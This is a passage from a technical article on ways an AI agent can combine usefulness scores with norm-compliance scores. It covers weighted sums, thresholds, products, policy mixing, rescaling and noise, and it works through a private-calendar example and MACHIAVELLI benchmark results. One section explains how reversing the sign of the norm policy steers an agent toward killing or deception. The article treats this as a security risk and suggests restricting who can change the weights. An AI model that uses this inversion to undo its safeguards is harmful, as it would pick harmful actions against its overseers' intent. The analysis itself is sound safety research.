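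The other rules can select such compromises. A hard threshold of 0.5 selects asking the manager, and so does the product rule, because 0.45 × 0.50 is much larger than the other two products. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that maximising the logarithm of a product can in theory reach options that a weighted sum misses. In the original example, any threshold above 0.30 and up to 0.60 selects C.

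Shah and Jeewa also tested Chebyshev scalarisation, which keeps the weights but replaces the sum. It measures how far each option falls short of an ideal on each score, multiplies the shortfalls by the weights, and chooses the option whose larger weighted shortfall is smallest. With an ideal of 1 on both scores, it would choose C for any w between 0.3 and 0.5. In the submarine task, it found three of the ten solutions, only one more than the weighted sum. In a second task with three objectives, it found 9 solutions, while the weighted sum found 12. A learning agent may therefore fail to find a compromise that its rule could select.

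Thresholds have a similar problem in tasks with several steps. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) presents a case with random outcomes in which an agent must meet a minimum on one objective and then save as much time as possible. No weighted sum leads to the best plan. An agent that applies the threshold to the average value of each action also misses it and ends up with a plan that is no better on either objective and worse on at least one.

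A weighted sum has one advantage over slack. Each candidate's total depends only on its own scores, so removing an action the agent didn't choose never changes the choice. If the colleague can't be reached, asking her drops off the list, and C ranks first for weights between 0.40 and 0.625. The agent then picks a more intrusive option because a better one is unavailable, which is easier to defend than a change caused by an option it wouldn't have chosen.

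### Who sets the weight, and from what evidence

A low weight on social acceptability helps the user who wants the meeting but hurts the colleague whose calendar the agent opens, so it makes little sense to let the user set the weight alone. An employer can set it for the whole office, ideally after asking the people affected, but few people could say whether 0.3 or 0.4 is right.

Choices between concrete actions are easier to make. If someone prefers asking the colleague to the other three candidates, we learn only that their weight w is between 0.32 and 0.93. Acceptability is worth about thirty times as much usefulness at the upper end of that range as at the lower end. Another well-chosen comparison can narrow this range. Suppose the agent could also ask two of the colleague's teammates, with a task score of 0.75 and a norm score of 0.80. This beats asking her directly only if w is below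 0.50, so the person's choice between the two rules out a large part of the range.

Observed behaviour leaves the same ambiguity. Cavalcante Siebert, Mercuur and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms*, tried to infer such weights from the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the split, neither gets anything. They simulated proposers who worked out one demand from their own values (how much they cared about wealth compared with fairness) and another from norms (what others had accepted or rejected so far). Each proposer then demanded a weighted average of the two.

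Different weights could explain the same demands. If a proposer's values and norms both suggest demanding 600 out of 1,000, every weight gives 600. The researchers reduced this ambiguity by having the observer play further rounds with the proposer or ask "what if" questions, and the questions needed fewer interactions. The people were simulated, although the researchers had tuned their behaviour to resemble 5,950 real demands and replies. Behaviour also reveals only what people do, so an agent that learned its weight in an office where people snoop would learn to snoop.

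A designer can instead calculate a weight that guarantees good behaviour. A policy is an agent's complete rule for choosing actions. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) states that if at least one ethical policy exists, some weight makes every policy with the highest weighted sum ethical. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes ethical embedding, an algorithmic method for finding such a weight.

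This calculation finds a weight high enough that the agent always puts ethics first, not a fair trade-off between ethics and usefulness. In the calendar example, the agent declines at any weight above 13.75. Like strict priority, ethical embedding therefore works better with a norm score that counts violations than with a classifier's continuous scores.

Perhaps the most practical way to set the weight is to run the agent on test tasks at many weights and show people the results. An employer can then judge whether one fewer privacy breach per hundred tasks is worth four more failures. But the breaches have to be counted without the norm model that steers the agent, because that model would miss the same breaches in the count that it missed when ranking actions.

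### Adding scores is not the same as mixing policies

If an agent draws its next action at random, a designer can average the probabilities that a task policy and a norm policy assign to each action. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes an earlier agent that averaged a policy learned from the task's reward with one learned from a human trainer's feedback.

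Mixing the task policy with the norm policy resembles a weighted sum but gives much weaker protection against norm violations. Suppose the task policy gives opening the private calendar a probability of 0.9 and the norm policy gives it 0. In an equal mixture, the action has a probability of 0.45. Sampling from this mixture is equivalent to tossing a coin to choose a policy, and whenever the toss selects the task policy, norms have no effect on the action. Over ten such decisions, the chance that the agent never opens the calendar is 0.55¹⁰, or about 0.25%. Reducing the probability of opening it at a single decision to below 1% would require giving the norm policy almost 99% of the weight.

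Multiplying the policies does rule out the action, because 0.9 × 0 is zero. *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language* (2017) gives the standard formula, which multiplies the two probabilities for each action, then divides by the sum of these products so that the results sum to 1. *Directed Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (2018) uses the same multiplication with an adviser whose policy puts all its probability on particular actions, so the agent has to choose one of them.

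An agent could also take the action with the highest mixed probability instead of drawing at random. If its only candidates were opening the calendar and asking, it would ask whenever the norm policy had more than 44% of the mixture. But with nine equally acceptable alternatives to opening the calendar, the norm policy would have to split its probability among them, about 0.11 each. In a half-and-half mixture, each alternative would have about 0.06 and opening the calendar would have 0.45, so the agent would open it. A weighted sum of the original norm scores avoids this problem because all nine alternatives can score 0.95.

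*Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) compared adding, mixing and multiplying in small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger. The second signal came from a simulated teacher who labelled moves right or wrong. One method added a bonus to the Q-values of approved moves. Another mixed the policies by giving control to the teacher's policy with a certain probability. The paper's own method multiplied the teacher's policy by the agent's.

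The table shows the results in Pac-Man, where 0 means the agent did as well as it would have without a teacher and higher is better.

| Method | Teacher always right | Teacher right 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a bonus | 0.58 | −0.33 |
| Mixing | 0.34 | −2.87 |
| Multiplying | 0.77 | −0.01 |

Multiplying did best in both conditions, but it was also the only method that used the teacher's known reliability. In an intermediate condition, adding did better than multiplying in Pac-Man and worse in Frogger. The teacher and the game reward were both evidence about which move would win. A norm score measures something different from the task score, so a method that is good at pooling evidence about winning may not be good at trading usefulness against norms.

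Griffith and colleagues also varied the size of the bonus. In Pac-Man, a large bonus helped when the teacher was right 80% of the time but badly hurt performance when the teacher was right 55% of the time. The best weight on a norm score therefore depends on both how much the designer cares about norms and how much they trust the norm model.

### A test of mixing on MACHIAVELLI

In 2023, Pan and colleagues introduced MACHIAVELLI, a collection of 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenes. The player repeatedly chooses from a list of actions, and labels record whether an action involves, for example, deception, theft or killing.

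Pan and colleagues also built an agent with an "artificial conscience". Three scores estimate how immoral an action is, how much it harms others' well-being and how power-seeking it is. They trained the agent with the thresholded penalty from *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, but gave each score its own cut-off.

Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, mixed a norm policy into agents already trained only to win points, without retraining them. They used ten of the benchmark's 30 test games, chosen to cover many kinds of violation, and trained a separate agent on each game for 50,000 steps. They also trained a classifier for each kind of behaviour they wanted to control.

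The classifiers give every available action a logit for, say, killing. To discourage killing, the method reverses the signs of the logits and applies softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into probabilities that sum to 1. The agent then draws its action from:

(1 − α) × task policy + α × norm policy

Here α is the norm policy's share of the mixture. Mujtaba and colleagues cite this method to Griffith and colleagues, who multiplied the two policies instead of mixing them.

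In one of their scenes, the player stands over a wounded man and can either snap his neck or take his supplies and leave him alive. Suppose the killing classifier gives these actions logits of 3 and −2 (invented figures). The norm policy then gives killing a probability of 0.7%. If the task policy gives it 90%, an agent that mixes the two policies equally (α = 0.5) kills the man 45% of the time, even though the classifier clearly identified the killing.

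The table gives points as a percentage of those available and violations on a scale where random play scores 100. Each mixture agent tried to reduce one kind of violation, and its row averages the results of agents that targeted different kinds.

| Agent | Points | Total violations |
|---|---|---|
| Task policy only | 29.67 | 162 |
| Trained with the thresholded penalty | 27.65 | 106 |
| Mixture, α = 0.2 | 19.2 | 106 |
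| Mixture, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 |
| Norm policy only (α = 1) | 11.9 | 95 |
| Random play | 11.98 | 100 |

Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that their method behaves more ethically than the agent trained with the penalty, and they emphasise that α = 0.5 reduces violations by 62 points compared with the task policy alone. Both statements match the table, but at α = 0.5 the agent also loses nearly half its score, and random play has the same number of violations. The α = 0.5 agent scores 44% lower than the penalty agent and commits about 5% fewer violations.

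The mixture at α = 0.2 is easier to compare with the penalty agent because their violations are equal. The penalty agent earns 27.65 points and the mixture 19.2, so the penalty agent does better on these totals.

### Why mixing cost so many points

This is probably partly because the norm policy has no preference among harmless actions. If a scene offers three harmless choices with similar logits, the norm policy gives each a probability of about a third, including the two that don't help the player. An agent with α = 0.5 therefore picks almost at random half the time in such a scene. This would also explain why the norm policy alone wins no more points than random play.

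A weighted sum of raw scores wouldn't have this particular problem. If all three actions had a norm score of 0.95, the norm term would add the same amount to each, and the agent would take the most useful one. So the results are evidence about mixing and sampling, and they don't show that a weighted sum would lose as many points.

Two further results support this explanation. Mujtaba and colleagues also applied the mixture to the penalty agent, which already behaved fairly well. At α = 0.2, its points fell by a third, from 27.65 to 18.3, while its total violations fell only from 106 to 104.

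They also reversed the sign in the formula so that the mixture encouraged violations. At α = 0.2, the task-only agent then earned 19.3 points with 108 total violations, almost the same as the 19.2 points and 106 violations it had when steered away from violations. Both versions cut violations by about a third, so most of the reduction at this setting can't have come from the norm signal. Mujtaba and colleagues observe that the games tie points to unethical behaviour, so an agent that plays worse may get fewer opportunities to do harm.

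The total understates how well an agent avoids the one kind of violation it targets. Even an agent that used the true labels to avoid one kind at a time had a total of 82. At α = 0.5, mixture agents steered away from deception scored 79 for deception, compared with 142 for the task-only agent and 98 for the penalty agent. The mixture beat the penalty agent on all ten kinds of violation when each was targeted, though the paper gives two different figures for physical harm.

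Once α is large, the direction of steering also matters for the targeted kind of violation. At α = 0.8, deception scored 71 when the researchers steered against it and 159 when they steered towards it. So the classifiers carry useful information, but no single agent achieved all ten low scores, and the penalty agent had to restrain every kind of violation at once.

This is one of several reasons the experiment doesn't cleanly compare mixing with a threshold. The penalty agent trained with its penalty, so it could learn harmless ways to win points, while the mixture altered an already trained agent whose training had not required it to find them. The two also used different norm classifiers. Mujtaba and colleagues value their approach partly because an operator can change α without hours of retraining for each game, and someone whose standards change often may accept a lower score for that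 flexibility.

The classifiers raised many false alarms. On average, each classifier detected 90% of the violations of its kind, but the average F1 score, which combines the share of violations detected with the share of alarms that are correct, was only 0.24. These figures suggest that roughly one alarm in seven was correct. Mujtaba and colleagues argue that false alarms pose less risk in these games because they make the agent more cautious. But they can still make the agent lose points, as they can with a hard threshold.

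The comparison with language model agents is weak evidence about current systems. Pan and colleagues had used GPT-4, but Mujtaba and colleagues replaced it with LLaMA 2 7B, a small open model that Meta released in 2023. It earned 12.84 points with 104 violations, barely different from random play. When prompted to behave morally, it earned 12.39 points with 97 violations. A stronger model might find routes through the games that are both useful and acceptable, but this experiment can't show how often such routes exist.

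### Reversing the sign

Reversing the formula's sign can also undo training. When Mujtaba and colleagues steered the penalty agent towards violations at α = 0.8, its score for killing rose from 102 to 163, nearly the same as that of the agent trained without a penalty. Deception rose from 98 to 162. The total rose much less, from 106 to 111, because each agent again targeted only one kind of violation.

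The researchers present this as a useful form of control, for example when the original training discouraged the wrong behaviour. It is also a security problem, because anyone who can edit the agent's settings can make it use its norm model to pick harmful actions. The more accurately the model detects violations, the better the agent will be at this. The other rules have the same weakness, since an attacker could replace every norm score n with 1 − n before the agent combines the scores. An operator who allows changes to w or α should therefore restrict who can make them and have the software reject weights outside the intended range.

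## Which rules survive a change of scale?

A weight of 0.3 on norms has a definite meaning only while the usefulness and norm scores keep their units. Replacing a probability of success with a 10-point rating, or one norm model with another, changes the numbers even if the judgements behind them stay the same. Whether the agent then acts differently depends on the rule for combining the scores.

The table lists changes to the scores that never alter the chosen action. A strictly increasing transformation is any change that keeps higher scores higher, such as taking the logarithm of positive scores.

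| Rule | Changes that never alter the choice | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic ordering, no slack | Any strictly increasing transformation of either score | The rule uses only whether one score is above, equal to or below another, and f(x) > f(y) exactly when x > y |
| Hard threshold | The same, if the cut-off c becomes f(c) | n ≥ c exactly when f(n) ≥ f(c), so the same candidates pass, and their order on the task score stays the same |
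| Product rule, positive scores | Multiplying every task score by a > 0 and every norm score by b > 0 | (a × t) × (b × n) = ab × (t × n), so every product grows by the same factor |
| Weighted sum | Adding p to every task score and q to every norm score | The total becomes the old total plus (1 − w)p + wq, which is the same for every candidate |

Multiplying both scores by the same positive number also leaves the ranking by weighted sum unchanged, but multiplying them by different numbers can change it. Adding constants to the scores can change the ranking by product.

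### Both failures in the calendar example

Suppose the designer starts rating usefulness from 0 to 10, which multiplies every task score by 10. Or suppose a new norm model scores every action 2 points higher than the old one did. The sums below use equal weights.

| Candidate | Sum | Sum, task scores × 10 | Product | Product, norm scores + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: open her private calendar | 0.600 | 4.650 | 0.270 | 2.070 |
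| B: ask her | 0.775 | 3.475 | 0.570 | 1.770 |
| C: email the whole team | 0.650 | 3.800 | 0.420 | 1.820 |
| D: decline | 0.520 | 0.745 | 0.050 | 0.150 |

Multiplying the task scores by 10 changes the sum's top-ranked action from B to A, because the calendar's lead in usefulness grows from 0.30 to 3 while its deficit in acceptability stays at 0.65. The product still ranks B first because every action's product grows tenfold. A designer who notices the problem can restore the sum's original ranking by raising w to 10/11, or about 0.91.

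Adding 2 to the norm scores raises every sum by 1, so B still has the highest sum. But A now has the highest product, because A is 1.5 times as useful as B, while B's norm score is now only 1.3 times A's, down from 3.2 times. Adding any number above 1 causes the same switch.

Q-values and ratings from −10 to 10 can be negative, and multiplying them causes the same sign problem as multiplying logits. In practice, designers add a constant to make all the scores positive, but the size of the constant can affect which action ranks first. The product therefore suits scores with a true zero, such as probabilities.

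### Scaling within the list of candidates

The usual repair is to compute a common scale from the current list. Four methods are common:

- Min-max scaling subtracts the lowest score on the list and divides by the range, so the worst candidate gets 0 and the best gets 1.
- Standardising subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread.
- Ranking replaces each score with its position, counting from 1 for the worst.
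- Softmax with a temperature T replaces each score s with e^(s/T) and divides by the total for the list. A low temperature exaggerates differences and a high one flattens them.

Min-max scaling and standardising give the same results after a constant is added to every score or every score is multiplied by the same positive number. Ranking gives the same results after any strictly increasing transformation. Softmax is unaffected by an added constant, but multiplying the scores has the same effect as changing the temperature.

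But all four make a candidate's score depend on the other candidates. The next table shows which candidate ranks first under a weighted sum with w = 0.45, with and without D, the option to decline. In the softmax rows, only the task scores are transformed.

| Scaling | Choice from A, B, C, D | Choice from A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| None | B | B |
| Min-max | B | A |
| Standardising | B | A |
| Ranks | A | A |
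| Softmax, T = 0.1 | A | A |
| Softmax, T = 1 | B | B |
| Softmax, T = 10 | D | B |

With min-max scaling and the full list, B totals 0.78 and A totals 0.55. Deleting D, the option to decline, reverses this order. D had by far the lowest task score, so removing it shrinks the range of task scores from 0.85 to 0.30. A's lead over B in scaled usefulness then grows from 0.35 to 1, while B's lead in scaled acceptability grows only from 0.94 to 1. A still totals 0.55 but B drops to 0.45, so the agent opens the private calendar.

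In the original units, min-max scaling multiplies the value of a norm point, measured in task points, by the range of the task scores divided by the range of the norm scores. At w = 0.45, a norm point is worth 1.01 task points with D on the list and 0.38 without it, although nobody decided to value acceptability less. A and B still switch places when a norm point is worth 0.46 task points.

The problem is worse with only two candidates. If one action is more useful and the other more acceptable, min-max scaling gives the first a usefulness of 1 and an acceptability of 0, and the second the reverse. The agent then takes the more useful action whenever w is below 0.5, no matter how much more acceptable the other is.

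Ranks have this problem on lists of any length. If every candidate is Pareto-optimal and no scores tie, the order by usefulness is the reverse of the order by acceptability, so each candidate's two ranks add to the same number. Any w below 0.5 then selects the most useful action, and any w above 0.5 selects the most acceptable one. A compromise can win only if the list contains inferior candidates. For example, asking her directly beats "ask her assistant" on both scores, yet adding "ask her assistant" to the list changes the choice at w = 0.45 from A to B.

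One argument for ranks comes from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which describes a training method that discards the size of reward scores, on the grounds that reward models learn from comparisons and only the order of their outputs can be trusted. A gap of 0.6 might mean a lot in one part of the scale and nothing in another. Discarding size seems too strict for norm scores, because it treats the gap between a rude action and a polite one like the gap between two polite ones.

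Rescaling scores within the candidate list is most dangerous before a hard threshold. If the only candidates are opening the calendar (norm score 0.30) and reading the colleague's private messages (0.05), min-max scaling turns these scores into 1 and 0, so opening the calendar passes any threshold. The threshold therefore has to be applied to the norm model's original scores.

Min-max scaling also distorts the product rule, because it gives the worst candidate on either score a zero, which makes that candidate's product zero. Without D, A has zero acceptability and B has zero usefulness, so the agent emails the whole team. Edalatpanah (2026), in *PEJWAK*, constructed a supplier-selection problem in which five of eight suppliers got a weighted product of zero, each because it was the worst on one of five criteria.

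*OneTrans-GSR* (2026), a system for ranking recommendations, raises low scaled scores to a small positive floor before taking their weighted geometric mean. With equal weights, this mean ranks options in the same order as the product. In the calendar example without D, a floor of 0.01 leaves C first, but a floor of 0.2 makes A and B tie for first, so the choice of floor also affects what the agent does.

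### Rank reversal in decision analysis

Decision analysts call this rank reversal and have argued about it since the 1980s. Mazurek and Calvo (2025), in *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP*, trace its systematic study to Belton and Gear, who examined the analytic hierarchy process (AHP). This method derives scores from pairwise comparisons and, in its original form, makes the scores on each criterion add up to 1. Belton and Gear showed that adding an inferior option, or a near copy of an existing one, could change the order of the others.

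Saaty and Vargas replied that a new option may legitimately change the decision. They proposed dividing each score by the best option's score instead of by the total. Dyer disagreed and treated many reversals as violations of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Dyer's position fits language model agents better, because their lists of candidate actions can change by chance.

*Closing a 17-Year Gap* (Cabral, Giarda and colleagues, 2025) tested 27 combinations of method and dataset, reproduced from 20 published methods. Making a losing option slightly worse changed the winner in only one combination. Comparing the options in pairs and rebuilding the ranking from the results gave an inconsistent order in 13. An agent needs only the winner, so the first result is somewhat reassuring. But that first test was designed to keep each worsened option between its original neighbours in the ranking,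 which is a much smaller change than removing a candidate.

Edalatpanah shows how min-max scaling causes reversals. Changing the list of options stretches and shifts each score separately, which preserves the order on each score but changes how much a difference on one score counts relative to a difference on another. In the supplier problem, adding a supplier that was worse than all the others on all five criteria reversed the order of three pairs, though the winner stayed the same. Edalatpanah counted these reversals using a new rule for combining scores, not a plain sum.

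Edalatpanah also proves that fixed bounds prevent such reversals, and they also prevent them in a weighted sum. Designers can use the ends of the scale as bounds, set them by hand as Ahn and colleagues did for SayCan, or measure typical scores once. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) estimates each reward's mean and standard deviation from a large sample of outputs before training, then keeps those numbers fixed.

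Fixed scaling is another way to set w, but it makes w easier to interpret. With standardised scores, w = 0.5 means that a typical difference in usefulness counts as much as a typical difference in acceptability. Fixed scaling works poorly if the size of a typical difference varies a lot between tasks, as it can for Q-values when rewards differ.

Some recent systems for language models use whole methods from decision analysis. *ValuePilot* (Luo, Lam and colleagues, 2025) uses PROMETHEE to rank an agent's possible actions on six values, such as security and fairness. For each value, PROMETHEE uses an S-shaped curve to convert the difference between two actions' scores into a degree of preference between 0 and 1. It then weights the values by the user's priorities and ranks each action by how strongly it is preferred to the others, minus how strongly they are preferred to it.

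Other candidates therefore affect the ranking, but reversals should be rare here because the curve is nearly straight for score differences below about 1, and an exactly straight curve would give the same ranking as a weighted sum. Luo and colleagues report that ValuePilot agreed with the choices of 40 people more closely than models such as GPT-4o did. That comparison covers the whole system, so it doesn't show that PROMETHEE improves on a plain sum of the same scores.

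*MatrixReward* (2026) scores each answer by its distance from two imaginary answers, one with the group's best value on every criterion and one with the worst. With equal weights, it selects B in the calendar example with or without D. But the imaginary answers depend on which answers are in the group, and Mazurek and Calvo list TOPSIS, the method *MatrixReward* follows, among those prone to reversals.

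### What training on several rewards has shown

Most recent evidence on normalising several scores comes from training language models. In a common method called GRPO, a model writes a group of answers to the same prompt and learns more from those that score above the group's average. The group resembles a list of candidate actions. When there are several rewards, developers often add them and then standardise the total.

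Standardising the total doesn't change the order of the answers, so it can't correct for a difference in spread between the rewards. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that the reward with the larger spread dominates the total. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the total are about 0.20 and 0.98. Standardising each reward before adding makes both correlations about 0.71.

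They also trained models to translate English into readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability reward varied more, and training on the raw sum raised readability but lowered accuracy. One model ended up answering in simple English instead of Japanese. A separate judge model preferred that model's output to the original model's only 35.6% of the time, compared with 68.8% for a model trained with each reward standardised before they were added. *Two is better than one* (2026) also found that adding two rewards before normalising them reduced accuracy, because one outweighed the other.

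The arithmetic is the same in training and re-ranking, but the damage may be smaller in re-ranking because the agent can only choose from its list. A model in training can drift a long way towards whatever the larger reward favours.

Standardising can also mislead, because it magnifies small differences. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), on training agents for dementia care, notes that a reward with little variation but a consistent signal, such as safety violations, becomes large after standardising. This is useful if the small differences are real. But if an agent's candidate actions are all polite and have norm scores between 0.94 and 0.96, standardising makes those differences count as much as large differences in usefulness, even if they come only from the wording.

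Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, also standardise each reward separately before weighting it. They found that a model may keep maximising the easier reward even when the harder one has a larger weight. Counting the easier reward only once the harder one reached a threshold worked better. This only weakly supports using thresholds in re-ranking, where the candidates already exist and it doesn't matter how hard an objective is to learn.

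### Likelihoods depend on wording

Another problem with using likelihood as a task score is that it depends on wording, so two descriptions of the same action can get very different scores. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes how different ways of saying the same thing compete for probability. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 scored "USA" above "Canada", but it scored "Canada" above "U.S. of A."

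In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) measured the effect of rare words on seven open models by filling the same sentence patterns with common or rare nouns, verbs and adjectives. The log probability per word fell by an average of 2.58 (in natural logarithms) from the most common words to the rarest, making each word about 13 times less likely. Dividing by length doesn't remove this effect, because the figure is already per word.

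The models still assigned higher likelihoods to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones with similar words. Their accuracy was only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points lower with very rare words than with common ones. Likelihoods are therefore safer for comparing descriptions in the same style, so a designer can have the agent write every candidate in the same plain format.

Under the product rule, wording that makes an action 13 times less likely lowers its combined score as much as dividing its norm score by 13. With a weighted sum, the ranking also depends on whether the designer uses the likelihood or its logarithm. If the weights are equal and two descriptions have likelihoods of 0.107 and 0.012, the likelihoods differ by 0.095, so a norm-score advantage of 0.10 outweighs the difference. Their logarithms differ by 2.2, which a norm-score advantage can't outweigh because norm scores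 range from 0 to 1.

The simplest remedy is to divide the log probability by the number of tokens, but *True Knowledge Comes from Practice* (2024) found that this overcorrects. A model may split "chop" into "ch" and "op", and once it has written "ch", "op" is almost certain. If the two tokens have probabilities of 0.10 and 0.95, the word has a probability of 0.095, but the geometric mean per token is 0.31, which ranks it above a one-token word with a probability of 0.20. The paper therefore divides by the number of words.

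Holtzman and colleagues propose another remedy, dividing a description's probability by its probability after a neutral prompt. Rare wording lowers both probabilities, so much of its effect cancels. On one set of common-sense questions, dividing raised GPT-3's accuracy from 61.0% to 66.7%, while averaging over tokens lowered it to 57.4%. On a test of choosing how a passage continues, averaging raised accuracy from 57.6% to 77.2%, while dividing lowered it to 53.5%.

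Later work hasn't settled on one correction. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) found that dividing by character count often beat dividing by token count, but not on every dataset or for every training method. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested length and neutral-prompt corrections on models that read images. Both helped when the shorter answer was right and hurt when the longer one was, so the average gain was small or negative. A designer would have to test any correction on the agent's own actions.

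One can also add up the probabilities of different strings for the same action. *CausalPlan* (2025) merges variants of a command that differ only in capitals or punctuation, and *Agent Behavior Maps* (2026) defines an action's probability as the sum over every token sequence that produces it. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) objects that paraphrases rarely mean exactly the same thing, so we have no reason to expect them to be equally probable. The objection is fair for sentences, but an agent has no reason to rank two commands differently if they open the same calendar.

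*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that competition from unlisted strings can't change which candidate is most likely if their total probability is less than the gap between the top two candidates. Ranking by likelihood times norm score requires a stricter check. Suppose two actions have likelihoods of 0.50 and 0.20 and norm scores of 0.60 and 0.95, and unlisted strings have a total probability of 0.15. The gap of 0.30 passes the original check, and the products are 0.30 and 0.19. But if all the probability on unlisted strings belonged to the second action, its product would be 0.33 and it would rank first.

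The designer can avoid most of these problems by giving each candidate a single-token code and reading the probability of that code. *Stateful CARS* (2026) warns against reading only the first token of a longer label, because that token's probability isn't the probability of the action.

### Longer lists make probabilities smaller

Agents that score a list of candidates often rescale the probabilities of the listed options to add up to 1. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), for example, applies softmax only to the names that an agent may choose. Each new candidate lowers the probabilities of the others. Norm scores don't shrink, because the norm model scores each action separately. As the list grows, norms therefore have more influence on a weighted sum of the two scores.

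Suppose the task scores in the calendar example are likelihoods before rescaling. They add up to 2.25, so A to D get probabilities of 0.40, 0.27, 0.31 and 0.02. With equal weights, the agent asks the colleague. Adding 24 mediocre candidates, each with an unscaled likelihood of 0.50 and a norm score of 0.80, raises the total to 14.25 and lowers the probability of asking to 0.042 and of declining to 0.004. Asking now leads declining by only 0.039 on the task score and still trails it by 0.04 on the norm score. The agent therefore declines, although the unscaled likelihoods and norm scores of both actions are the same as before.

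An agent that proposes more candidate actions for difficult requests would become more cautious on those requests, which might look like good judgement. It would also become bolder if a filter shortened the list of candidates.

The product rule doesn't have this problem, because every probability has the same divisor, which cancels when two products are compared. For a weighted sum, the designer can divide each probability by the highest one on the list, much as Saaty and Vargas proposed. The most likely action then always has a task score of 1, and the 24 mediocre candidates no longer affect the choice between asking and declining. A new candidate that is more likely than all the others would still lower their task scores, so it is safer to use the unscaled likelihoods, corrected for wording, where the model provides them.

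## What happens when the scores are wrong?

A change of scale stretches or shifts every score in a known way, so a designer who notices it can undo it. Errors are harder to undo, and different errors make different ranking rules less reliable. A norm model can be overconfident or underconfident and still put actions in the right order. Its scores can also vary at random or be consistently wrong for some kinds of action. If one model produces both the norm score and the task score, a single mistake can distort both.

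### Too sure, or not sure enough

Suppose the norm scores in the calendar example are right, and a new norm model halves every logit. A norm score of 0.95 has a logit of 2.94, and half that logit gives a score of 0.81. The scores for A to D become 0.40, 0.81, 0.55 and 0.91, so the new model is underconfident. A model that doubled every logit would be overconfident and give 0.16, 0.997, 0.69 and 0.9999. Both models keep the four actions in the same order by norm score, but the agent's choice can change.

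| Rule | Logits halved | Correct scores | Logits doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, w = 0.35 | A: open her calendar | B: ask her | B |
| Hard threshold, c = 0.65 | B | B | C: email the team |
| Product rule | B | B | B |
| Lexicographic ordering, slack 0.05 | D: decline | B | B |
| Lexicographic ordering, no slack | D | D | D |

Underconfidence moves the norm scores closer together, which has the same effect on the weighted sum as lowering w. B's total falls from 0.723 to 0.675 and A's rises from 0.690 to 0.723, so the agent chooses A and opens the calendar. Overconfidence raises C's norm score from 0.60 to 0.69, above the cut-off of 0.65. C is then the most useful action that passes, so the agent emails the whole team.

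Neither error would have affected a cut-off of exactly 0.5, because a score of 0.5 has a logit of zero, which stays zero when halved or doubled. The product rule keeps choosing B here until the logits shrink to about a quarter of their correct size. Strict lexicographic ordering uses only the order of the norm scores, so neither error affects it. Allowing slack removes this protection, because halving the logits widens the gap between asking and declining from 0.04 to 0.10.

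If an agent ranks its options by a single score, errors that leave the order correct do no harm. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a scorer which ranks every output correctly is optimal for picking the best of several samples, even if its numbers are far off. The proof doesn't carry over to two scores, because the ranking by a weighted sum or a product also depends on how far apart the options are on each score.

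The task score can have the same fault. The fault affects the weighted sum and the product rule, but not the hard threshold, which uses only the order of the task scores.

### Random noise

Noise can change the order of the actions under any rule. Strict lexicographic ordering is the most sensitive to noise in the norm score because it ranks actions by even the smallest difference in that score. If rewording a description moves its logit up or down by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1, asking the colleague outranks declining about 12% of the time.

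That particular switch is harmless. A more worrying one puts the private calendar above asking the colleague. With the same noise, the chance of this is:

| Rule | Chance that A ranks above B |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum, w = 0.35 | 38% |
| Hard threshold, c = 0.5 | 20% |
| Product rule | 10% |
| Hard threshold, c = 0.65 | 7% |
| Weighted sum, w = 0.8 | 1% |
| Lexicographic ordering, no slack | 0.4% |

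These figures come from invented scores and an invented amount of noise, so the table's ranking of the rules does not hold in general. They show that the margin matters more than the kind of rule. The weighted sum is the worst rule at w = 0.35, where A and B are nearly level, and nearly the best at w = 0.8. The threshold fails whenever noise raises A's acceptability score above the cut-off, however acceptable the alternatives are, because A then has the highest task score of the actions that pass.

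If wording causes the noise, a designer can easily reduce it by having the agent describe each action in several ways and average the logits. If the errors are independent, using four descriptions halves the standard deviation and lowers the chance that A passes a cut-off of 0.5 from 20% to about 4.5%. The misjudged descriptions in the text-game experiment on wording suggest that this would help, though no one appears to have tested it for ranking an agent's actions.

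### Choosing the best action also selects errors

An agent chooses an action that scored well, and actions score well partly because of errors in their favour. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the option with the highest estimate will turn out worse than estimated, on average, even if each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reprints an example in which three options have exactly the same value and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is on average 0.85 too high. With ten options, it is 1.54 too high. So if ten actions all have a true norm score of 0.70, and the norm model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.10, the highest-scoring one will score about 0.85 on average.

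The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is no higher. Its estimate minus its true value is therefore at least as large as the same difference for the best option. That difference averages zero for the best option, so the chosen option's estimate is, on average, at least as high as its true value.

The problem shrinks only slowly as the options' true values move further apart. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixes a simulation error that had made the original paper's figures too low. With three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 rather than 0.22, and the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time.

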